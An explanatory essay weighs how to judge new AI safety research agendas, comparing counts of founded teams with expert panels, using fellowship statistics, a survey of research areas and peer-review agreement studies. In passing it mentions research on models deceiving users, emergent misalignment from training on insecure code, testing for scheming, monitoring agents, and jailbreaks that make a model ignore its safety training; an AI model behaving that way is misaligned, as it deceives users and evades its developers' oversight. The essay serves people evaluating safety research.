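# Judging the quality of new AI safety research agendas

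## What a research agenda is and what programs count

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm from systems more capable than any that exist today. Some researchers experiment on trained models, looking inside them to see how they reach their answers or testing whether they will deceive their users. Others work on mathematical theory, hardware security, or how governments should oversee the companies that build AI. Researchers in the field work at AI companies, universities, government institutes, and small nonprofits and startups.

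Many people entered the field through a training fellowship, a program of a few months that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The largest, MATS, has run since late 2021. Its fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project, with a stipend, a computing budget and a mentor from an organization such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. Most then stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers. Philanthropic donors pay for this and want evidence of what it achieves. Ryan Kidd, writing as co-director of MATS, noted that funders may judge it by what its alumni achieve, in a comment on Catalyze Impact's grant application for its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*.

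A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods, pursued over years, with reasons for thinking the answers would reduce risk from AI. A single experiment is too small to be an agenda, and a subject such as "interpretability" (the study of what goes on inside a model) is too broad, since several teams can work on it with incompatible plans. A new fellow usually works on someone else's ideas. MATS divides its places into streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Such a mentor is a research lead, a person who sets the direction of a research team and is responsible for its results.

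### An example: the Timaeus agenda

Timaeus is a nonprofit whose co-founder and executive director, Jesse Hoogland, is a MATS alumnus. Its position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (2025), claims that developers cannot reliably get the behavior they want from a model by changing its training data unless they understand the structures that form inside it. Most techniques for aligning a model, or making it pursue the aims its developers intend, work by changing this data. The data shape the model's internal structures, which help determine how it generalizes to situations its training did not cover.

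The method comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics about models in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behavior. The theory predicts that a learning process will sometimes favor a simpler model over a more accurate but more complex one. If large neural networks behave this way, a model might learn a crude rule that fits its training data fairly well instead of the subtler rule its developers meant to teach. To explain how training data produce a model's behavior, Timaeus uses the theory to link four kinds of structure: patterns in the training data, the shape of the "loss landscape" (how large the model's errors are at each parameter setting), the stages of the learning process, and the computation inside the model.

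Some of the questions that follow are quite specific. One, from MATS's description of the team's fellowship stream, *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, is whether one can predict what fraction of harmful code in the data causes emergent misalignment. This is when a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. To explain why the answers would reduce risk, Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI with the steam engine, since engineers needed to understand steam engines scientifically before they could prevent disasters.

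The people around this agenda have moved more than once. Hoogland became interested in how models develop during training while he was a MATS fellow, then helped organize two conferences from which the agenda grew. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, left academia in early 2025 to direct the research. In 2026 Hoogland announced a new organization that brings together researchers from Timaeus and from the Alignment Team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It launched as Sequent and, according to Murfet, soon became Resolution. MATS has at different times named both Timaeus and Resolution among the organizations its alumni founded, although the two share, at least in part, the same line of research.

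### What programs publish

Programs usually count organizations. By a founded team, they mean a new organization or research group that a program's alumni started. MATS publishes the fullest record, and its figures have risen quickly. In mid-2026 it reported more than 500 researchers trained, over 200 papers and 12,300 citations, and said that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded active AI safety startups. The highest totals since then appear in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, a MATS page from autumn 2026.

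| Where the figures appeared | Alumni | Papers | Citations | Working in AI safety | Co-founders of AI safety startups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, call for summer 2026 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | about 80% | about 10% |
| MATS, call for autumn 2026 | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ | 80% of pre-2025 alumni | 10% |
| MATS, call for winter 2027 | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 75% of pre-2026 alumni | 10% |
| MATS, website, autumn 2026 | 631 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 75% | not stated |

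Citations more than doubled in under a year while the number of papers grew by about half, which is expected because older papers keep collecting citations. The fall from 80% to 75% coincided with a change in which alumni MATS included, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving the field.

The share of MATS alumni counted as founders has stayed at 10% throughout. It counts people, so two alumni who start one company count twice, and it excludes closed companies because it covers only "active" ones. MATS also reports more than 30 "initiatives" founded by alumni, a looser category, and in a funding appeal Kidd gave the 10% as the share who had founded "AI safety orgs or teams". None of these figures can be converted into a number of research agendas. They also leave out research leads who never founded anything. For example, Joseph Bloom, a MATS alumnus, heads the Model Transparency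 team at the UK AI Security Institute, a role that a count of startups would not include.

Other programs report similar outcomes using different measures. AI Safety Camp is an older and much cheaper program in which volunteers form project teams. It says its alumni have founded 10 organizations and taken 43 jobs in the field, and that projects begun at the camp later received $1.4 million in grants. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. It doesn't give a founder count, but it quotes two alumni who later co-founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

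Adding these totals would overstate the number of new teams. AI Safety Camp's alumni list includes two founders of Apollo Research, a London alignment organization, and one founder of the startup Leap Labs. MATS also lists both organizations among its alumni's companies. People often attend several programs. Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI safety fellows go* and found that over 10% of fellows later did another fellowship.

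Catalyze Impact, an incubator that exists to start organizations, set targets before its pilot began. It wanted at least 30% of the new organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, and the new organizations together to present at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences. In early 2025 it introduced eleven organizations from the pilot. One, led by Jacques Thibodeau and still in stealth, planned to automate safety research with AI agents. Another, Ronak Mehta's Lyra Research, had a similar plan. In a later update, Catalyze Impact listed the two men as co-founders of a single nonprofit, Coordinal Research, with $110,000 in seed money. The merger seemed sensible, and it reduced the number of organizations from the pilot.

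### Three questions inside one number

Programs that produce the same number of teams can differ greatly in how much they add. Suppose programs A and B have each produced four newly founded teams, and a successful project is worth 10 points if nobody else would have done it. All four of A's teams build tests for deception in chatbots, and an established laboratory is about to publish the same tests. Their work is sound, and as independent confirmation it is worth perhaps 1 point per team, so A has added 4 points. B's teams all work on problems that nobody else is working on. One has chosen a problem whose solution would make no difference to the danger, and another has a good problem but lacks the skill to make progress on it. The other two succeed, so B has added 20 points. If those two had also failed, A would have added more than B, but the count would still have been four each.

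The teams in this story fail for different reasons, each corresponding to a separate question. The first is whether the agenda matters, meaning that answering its questions would reduce risk. The second is whether this team is able to pursue it, and the third is whether the work adds to what others already do. The answers roughly multiply, so an agenda that does not matter is worth nothing however good the team is. If a team has a one-in-five chance of success, and others would have done half of the work anyway, its project is worth a tenth as much as the full result.

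Programs consider some of this when they choose people. Catalyze Impact planned to judge applicants on their track record and, separately, to have a panel of experts judge the proposed research on its path to impact, ability to scale and general promise. Neither list of criteria included overlap with existing work, though a panelist could have considered it under "promise". Once an organization exists, it adds one team to the published total, whatever the panel thought of it.

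A team's counterfactual value is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. A program that wants credit for its alumni has to consider both whether their team would exist without the program and whether others would have done the research without the team.

Most of the published evidence is about the program's role in starting the team, and it comes from the founders themselves. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. The answer about Apollo Research was that it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The answer about Timaeus was that something like its agenda would probably have existed anyway, but more than a year later. If so, MATS can take credit for the agenda starting that much sooner, which is worth a great deal if dangerous systems are close and much less if they are decades away. Neither answer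 is evidence about whether another group would have done comparable research.

Founders are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs and found none that had published a comparison group, such as applicants it had narrowly rejected. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She singled out MATS as one of the more transparent programs. MATS has warned that its 2025 alumni survey is skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, and that their views of what the program did for them are subjective.

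### Why there is so little to check against

A comparison group would show whether a program changes careers, but not whether the resulting research is good. Quality is unusually hard to judge in safety research because there is often no known result to check a judgement against, a problem people in the field call a lack of ground truth. Much of the work concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and success would mean that a disaster does not happen.

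The Timaeus agenda shows how far a research agenda can be checked. Researchers can train current models on different mixtures of ordinary and harmful code and see whether the theory predicts the point at which the models go wrong. They can't run the same test on much more capable models until those models exist, and even if the theory held for them, it would reduce risk only if developers acted on it. Nobody will ever be able to observe what would have happened without Timaeus, either.

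In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, a commenter from MATS defended the programs by arguing that most of the value of safety work lies in lowering the risk of human extinction. Nobody can observe that value in the near term, the commenter argued, and the proxies that people can observe might be badly misleading. One example from the discussion was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers commonly use it, and safety researchers still disagree about whether it has made AI safer or more dangerous.

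The same disagreement appears in the programs' own statistics. The organizers of AI Safety Camp consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance, while Constellation names OpenAI among the employers of its first cohort. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* measured the camp by the number of new researchers it produced. The evaluators cautioned that their conclusion depended heavily on the reader's views about AI safety, and that assessing the researchers' quality could change it. Although this was an outside review, the camp commissioned it and lists Arb Research among the organizations that grew out of conversations there.

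One critic in the audit's discussion objected that a program that cannot say what a good outcome is has no reason to do the work. Programs can write down their criteria before they look at the results, but by Thomas-Walters's count none of the 17 had done so before a cohort ran. Even criteria set in advance are still proxies, and people who disagree about which research lowers the risk will choose different ones.

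Four proxies are in use or under discussion. A program can count the teams its alumni found. It can convene an expert panel of researchers to score agendas against stated criteria. It can wait for uptake, which is later use of a team's work by people outside the team, such as extending a method or adopting a tool. Citations are a rough indicator of uptake. A funder can also give a grant a retrospective grade after its results are in.

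## The case for counting new teams

Counting takes the least work of the four methods. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations working on AI safety, then estimated their staff from their websites. He listed 70 technical organizations, 67 of them still active, with about 600 full-time staff. He calculated from their founding dates that the number of organizations was growing by 24% a year. A funder who wanted an expert panel to assess the same 70 organizations would have to recruit the panelists, agree on criteria and wait for the scores.

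Outsiders can also check and correct a count in a way they can't with a panelist's low opinion of an agenda. McAleese published his list, and readers soon found mistakes in it. One reader, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put the center's technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10, and noted that Chinese groups were missing.

A count also doesn't depend much on the judge's taste. In the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd named seven organizations that the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped to launch, and said he was excited by the incubator's work. A commenter was excited about two of the seven, quite negative about one, and confused or neutral about the rest, but both of them would count seven. The judge still has to decide what counts as an organization. McAleese's list has one entry for Steven Byrnes, who works alone, and one for the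 UK AI Security Institute, which has an estimated 50 technical staff.

### More attempts, more chances of a success

Suppose that nobody can tell good agendas from bad ones in advance, and that each new team has a 5% chance of an important result, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n teams gets such a result is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five teams, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. On these assumptions, a program with more teams is more likely to succeed, and reading the proposals would not predict its success any better than counting the teams. The teams must try different things, since twenty teams with the same plan would succeed or fail together.

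Kidd makes a similar argument in *AI safety undervalues founders*. If the field lacks good ideas, he favors a "hits-based approach", backing many long shots and expecting a few to make up for the rest. Startup investors work this way, but they can judge which companies succeeded by whether customers buy their products. A commenter on Kidd's post pointed out that safety nonprofits get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. If outsiders can't easily tell a success from a failure, money and people won't move to the team that succeeded, and extra attempts are worth less.

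### Hobbhahn's argument

Marius Hobbhahn made a fuller argument for new teams in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He had recently started Apollo Research and admitted that this biased him. He mainly argued that the field was wasting talent. He guessed that 2 to 20 times as many people could contribute as there were places for them, based on Apollo's own applicants and people whom other organizations and programs had turned away. The lower figure was for people who could do useful work within a month of being hired, and the higher one included those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He had no solid method for the estimate and hoped someone would do it properly.

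Hobbhahn doubted that existing organizations could grow fast enough to take these people on. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, compared with about 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo program. If alignment is about as hard, the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. A handful of existing organizations might manage tenfold growth every four years. Hobbhahn thought transformative AI could arrive by 2033 or earlier and wanted tenfold growth every two years, which would probably require new organizations.

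He thought little would be lost if a new organization failed, because many of the people involved would otherwise do no safety work and would still learn something. He also thought founders could start without a great agenda, replicating and extending other people's work until they had their own ideas. He gave two examples of agendas from fairly junior people that he would have funded with at least $500,000 for a year. One was Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, which became the Timaeus agenda. The other was Kaarel Hänni's work on finding out what a model knows from its internal activity, which led to Cadenza Labs. Both organizations still existed two years later, when McAleese listed them with an estimated eight and three staff, although their size is not evidence about their research.

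Many of the replies concerned money. Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, who worked primarily on technical safety grants. She wrote that seed funding for inexperienced founders often led to complications, and that she set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's PhD or career change. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, thought that even if donations doubled, the fund would prioritize independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations.

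Ben West raised a different objection. He thought most people who could found an organization could also be managers in an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. Hobbhahn replied that this depended on how much managing they would get to do, whether their agenda differed from existing ones, and how large the field needed to become. He agreed that founding was not the best move for most people. In the LessWrong discussion of *There should be more AI safety orgs*, one commenter had once shared West's view but changed it after talking to people at these organizations. Large organizations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one project's bad reputation can spread to the rest. Another commenter wanted new teams to stay inside existing organizations, because more independent groups would mean more places where dangerous information could leak or safety work could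 accidentally make AI more capable.

### Does the premise still hold?

Money is much less scarce than it was in 2023. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026) expected Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. He wrote that it lacked people to assess grants and, to a lesser extent, founders. The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes assessed grants for another funder, objected that he could name five organizations able to use another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that some groups could do good with more money, but not enough good to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

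The surplus of junior applicants has persisted. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Kidd reported in 2025 that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, and the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold. At those rates the ratio of applicants to working researchers rises by 44% a year, though many applicants may not be people Hobbhahn would have wanted to hire.

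The field is now short of senior researchers. John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described organizations that could not take on more juniors, even with money available, because too few people could supervise them. A new team led by a recent fellow creates jobs but does not add an experienced supervisor. Hobbhahn's answer to this objection in 2023 was that every mentor starts out junior and that new organizations give people a place to learn. Learning takes time, however, and Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. Most of the technical organizations also expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable, which is a stronger reason to start new agendas than to start new teams on old ones.

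It is unclear whether the field has too few founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that it does. Its author guessed that founders start a few tens of organizations a year, of which "perhaps just a few" have much impact. But Coefficient Giving says it receives no promising applications for most of the work it wants to fund, so it chooses a gap and then looks for a founder to fill it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can tell agendas apart in advance. Coefficient Giving's staff evidently think they can tell which problems are worth a new team, even if they can't tell which team will succeed.

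### When the average stays fixed

Suppose n teams come from one distribution, so each has the same expected value, μ, before it starts. Their expected total value is then nμ, so twelve teams are worth twice as much as six in expectation. For two programs, A and B, the ratio of expected totals is (n_A/n_B) × (μ_A/μ_B). Counting teams gives only the first factor, so it is a fair proxy for value only if μ_A and μ_B are equal.

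The average value of a team can change as a program grows. If a program goes from four teams to eight and the average falls from 10 points to 6, the total value rises from 40 to 48, a gain of 20%, while the count rises by 100%. Kidd is willing to accept this kind of trade because he expects a larger field to achieve more in total even if the average researcher is less able. He would be right in this example, but anyone who relied on the count would overestimate the gain fivefold.

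People who know MATS well disagree about whether the average quality of its participants has declined. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, argued in a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders* that the median participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. The acceptance rate did not persuade Habryka, who worried that a prestigious program attracts people who are good at looking like suitable candidates. More such applicants would also lower the rate. One person who had attended both the fourth and the eighth programs guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The fourth had more people who impressed this participant, but also more who were very incompetent.

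Mentors' ratings changed little until the most recent cohort. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an analysis of MATS's selection data, gives average ratings out of ten of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for the sixth to ninth programs. But these ratings may not reliably identify potential founders. Kidd agreed with Habryka that more mentors now care mainly about skill at carrying out research. Kidd also thought the proportion of fellows strongly inclined to create new research directions had fallen, although their number had generally risen. According to Teichman, such people start most organizations.

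### A few teams may hold most of the value

Even if the average stays fixed, the total depends partly on luck, and much more so when teams are very unequal. Importance, ability and added contribution roughly multiply, and multiplying several independent factors tends to give a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that logarithm, sigma, is 2, the average team is worth 7.4 times as much as the median team, because a few extremely valuable teams pull the average up. About 84% of teams are then below average.

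The top tenth of teams hold a share of the value equal to Φ(σ − 1.28), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x, and 1.28 is the point with a tenth of the curve above it. When σ is 2, their share is Φ(0.72), or about 76%.

| | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 1 | Sigma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of value held by the top tenth of teams | 22% | 39% | 76% |
| Share held by the bottom half | 31% | 16% | 2% |
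| Standard deviation of ten teams' total value, relative to its expected value | 17% | 41% | 232% |
| Teams needed to bring that figure down to 20% | 8 | 43 | about 1,340 |

Now suppose program A starts ten teams and program B starts five, with each team's value drawn from the distribution with sigma 2. Each of the fifteen teams is equally likely to be the most valuable, so the chance that it belongs to B is one in three. The program with that team usually has the higher total, but A's other teams sometimes make up the difference, so B comes out ahead about a quarter of the time. With sigma at 0.5, B would come out ahead less than 1% of the time.

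The total becomes more predictable only slowly as the number of teams, n, grows. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of its expected value, is √(e^(σ²) − 1)/√n, which is 7.3/√n when σ is 2. The 1,340 teams in the last row of the table are about 19 times as many as McAleese found in the whole technical field.

A sigma of 2 is an assumption, though it is consistent with the guess that only a few of each year's new organizations have much impact. A lognormal distribution also leaves out teams that do harm, and such teams would make counts even less reliable. One of Kidd's critics spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization. The most obvious effect the critic had on any participant was that one left an unrelated job to help make AI more capable at OpenAI.

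Heavy tails strengthen the argument for making more attempts. With sigma at 2, the best of ten teams is typically worth about 20 median teams, and the best of forty about 69. Hobbhahn used similar reasoning against the claim that a few people produce most of the impact and the rest don't matter. He wrote that it is better to spread the bets, since nobody can easily predict who those few will be. But heavy tails also make the count a weaker measure of results, so a funder who paid for forty teams would learn very little from that number about whether the money had done any good.

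### When a count is informative

A program can fairly compare its counts of new teams across cohorts if it holds each cohort to the same entry standard. A falling acceptance rate doesn't show that the standard stayed the same, because the applicants may have changed. To check this, the program could ask the same judges to score a sample of founders' proposals from early and late cohorts without telling them the year of each. Counting was meant to avoid the need for judges, but this check would need them only for the sample.

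The number of teams also has to be large. If sigma is 2, the standard deviation of the total would be 2.2 times its expected value for the eleven organizations in Catalyze Impact's pilot, and still 1.3 times for 30 of the initiatives that MATS alumni have founded. Combining several years or programs would help if the entry bar stayed the same. Counts are more reliable for showing whether people are starting safety organizations at all, as in McAleese's figures for the whole field.

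Finally, funders should not reward the number of new teams itself, since a program can raise it by encouraging two would-be cofounders to start separate teams.

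## The case for expert panels

An expert panel replaces the count with judges' scores. This takes more work, but it is worthwhile if the judges notice things that a count leaves out. In the earlier example, a judge who builds tests for deception might have heard that an established laboratory was about to publish the same tests as program A's four teams, and given those teams low scores for novelty.

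Few people can make these judgements. To assess the Timaeus agenda, a judge has to know whether singular learning theory applies to large neural networks, whether the planned experiments could show that it doesn't, and what other teams have already learned about how models develop during training. A grant officer without that background would have to take the founders' word on most of these points.

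Panels can also score an agenda in its first month, when a funder has to decide whether to back it, while other researchers may take years to start using the results. Expert review may also be the only outside check that a piece of safety research gets. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small, and one person did all the coding.

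### How a panel works

Suppose a funder wants to compare eleven new organizations, the number in Catalyze Impact's pilot. It first chooses criteria and defines each score. "Importance, from 1 to 5" is too vague, since one judge may give a 3 to any respectable plan and another may save a 3 for the best plan of the year. It would be more useful to define a 5 as meaning that the agenda's answers would change how a leading AI company trains or tests its models. The funder then recruits several judges for each agenda and excludes anyone who has worked with the founders.

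Each judge reads the proposals alone, scores them, and notes how confident they are. They work separately at first because someone who hears a famous colleague's opinion may simply adopt it. Then the judges meet, look at where their scores differ most, and explain their reasons. One of them may have missed a paragraph, or may know of a paper that already answers the question. Afterwards each judge revises their own scores privately, with no obligation to agree. The funder averages the revised scores and records how far apart they were.

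How the funder combines the criteria can change the ranking. If one agenda scores 5 for importance, 5 for soundness and 1 for novelty, and another scores 4, 4 and 3, their averages are identical, but the products of their scores are 25 and 48. Multiplying the scores makes more sense than averaging them, because an important, well-planned agenda that repeats existing work adds very little.

### A survey that scored research areas

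In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with two statements about each of 105 areas of technical safety and security research. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. They then ranked the areas by a "promise" score, the product of the two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

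| Research area | Importance (number of raters) | Tractability (number of raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models for abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
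| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The first four rows are the top of the ranking. Experts considered the areas in the last two rows important but hard to advance with $10 million, and a funder with more money or patience might choose them anyway.

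Each score in the survey comes from very few people. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them rated at least one area. They left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. The top area would have fallen to sixth if one of the three people who rated its importance had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree". Respondents chose which areas to rate and were told to stick to those they knew. This is sensible, but it means many were probably rating their own field. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favored their own work.

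The definitions also affected the results. Theoretical areas ranked low, including the analysis of loss landscapes, which is close to what Timaeus does. That isn't surprising, since the question was about measurable progress within two years, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put slower research at a disadvantage. They also didn't ask whether other people were already doing the work.

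A bigger obstacle to using such a survey on new research leads is that it scores whole research areas rather than individual proposals. Two teams that monitor AI agents would both get their area's score of 19.70, even if one had a clever plan and the other a hopeless one. Judges have to read each team's proposal to tell them apart.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), of Anthropic and its fellowship program, measured how far safety researchers agree about specific proposals in *TASTE*. They wanted to know whether AI models can judge research as experts do, so they needed human judgements for comparison, which turned out to be hard to get. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

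The process started with 93 project proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellows. An AI model turned these into 45 prompts, each containing a description of a problem and a question about what research would help. It then drafted 80 new proposals for each prompt, and several rounds of selection left three per prompt, or 135 in total. Each was about a page long and listed a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach.

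Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, judged the proposals. Four of them scored the proposals for each prompt from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 meant something a research fellow might suggest over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. After scoring alone, the four judges discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then each revised their own scores. For every 15 proposals, a judge spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes in discussion. The whole exercise took about 90 hours of judges' time, or 40 minutes per proposal.

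To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked whether one judge's preference between two proposals matched that of the judges in the other pair. The two pairs had not talked to each other, so neither could have persuaded the other.

| Judge's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
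| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the judges agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion did not help. After discussion, agreement was clearly better than chance only among the strongly confident judgements, which made up about a fifth of the total. The 68% agreement rate comes from 58 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 80%, and the rise from 59% could be luck. Alternatively, discussion may mainly have helped judges learn which of their opinions they should be confident about, which would explain why agreement rose among the confident judgements and fell among the others.

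For their final test set, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one judge was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. Other judges agreed with the first judge on 77% of the judgments they made about the remaining 92 pairs. This is encouraging, but these were the easy cases. The pairs involve only 50 of the 135 proposals, and two of the ten judges supplied the preferred answer in 65 of them. A funder who relied on the 77% figure would greatly overestimate how much the panel could help in deciding about all 135.

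### Why the judges disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one judge had misread the proposal, and in 6%, both judges found the text confusing. In 9%, one judge did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 5%, it was unclear how well the proposals had to answer the prompt. Together these cases make up 37% of the total, and better writing and a short conversation should settle most of them.

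Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique that works on one kind of model will work on others. In 21%, the judges gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. The remaining 19% had other causes. In one discussion, two judges compared proposals about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One judge liked a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. The other found it unoriginal and preferred a different plan. They understood each other, but after talking it over, each still leaned toward their original choice.

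A funder can reduce disagreement about weights by deciding in advance how much each criterion counts. This would make the scores more consistent, but it would also replace the judges' priorities with the funder's. Disagreements about facts are harder to remove, and some will last until somebody does the research.

### How far this applies to research leads

The main problem is probably not that an AI model wrote all 135 proposals, although human readers may find such proposals harder to tell apart. Baig and colleagues also had judges compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and agreement was again about 50%, though this time there was no discussion stage. In December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of a real selection of projects for Anthropic's fellows. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and none of the selectors noticed that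 an AI had written them.

The difference in project length matters more. The proposals described four months of work for two fellows, while a research lead may pursue an agenda for years and change it several times. Timaeus's agenda grew out of two conferences, and a judge could have learned little about the later work from a page written before them. Longer proposals and interviews might help judges agree by giving them more information, but they might also make agreement harder because guesses about the distant future of AI would count for more.

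The judges also knew nothing about who would do the work. They were instructed not to penalize a proposal because someone else was working on the same idea but hadn't published it. That was fair to an AI model, which has no way of hearing about unpublished work. But unpublished overlap is exactly the problem with program A's four teams, so a panel that judges research leads would need the opposite rule.

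Even perfect agreement would not show that the judges were right. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. Their decisions would match but be worthless. One finding from *TASTE* is also a reason for caution about whether panel scores predict results. Baig and colleagues asked several AI models to compare proposals on importance, tractability and novelty. The human judges tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel and less tractable, but their preferences had almost no link to the models' ratings of importance. Either the models are bad at recognizing importance, or the judges gave it less weight than a funder would want.

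### Experts disagree in other fields too

Experts often disagree when they judge research. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had two separate committees review a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 37%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

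The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee. The conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, so the inconsistency doesn't seem to come from its size. When the organizers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers and said the other committee had been right in only 7%.

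The committees agreed least about the best papers. One recommended 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other recommended 25, with only three in common. The committees' consistency was 35% better than chance at the normal acceptance rate, but only 8% better for these top papers. Grant reviewers also agree less about the strongest applications. In the data in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the strongest.

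If a few teams produce most of the value, a funder most wants to know which of the good agendas are exceptional, and panels are worst at judging that. They should be more useful for weeding out weak agendas. A funder could have a panel reject the bottom half of the proposals and then choose among the rest in some other way, even by lottery, as Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, suggest for medical research.

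The most pessimistic result also comes from medical research. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, copying the agency's procedure. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. Reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses gave different scores. The applications were all strong and had eventually won funding, and applications of similar quality are hard to rank. The proposals in *TASTE*, which had survived several rounds of selection, may have been hard to rank for the same reason.

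Discussion made reviewers look more consistent than they were. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides on the same research program, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A different panel would have reached different conclusions, and a funder who convened only one panel would not know this from seeing its members agree.

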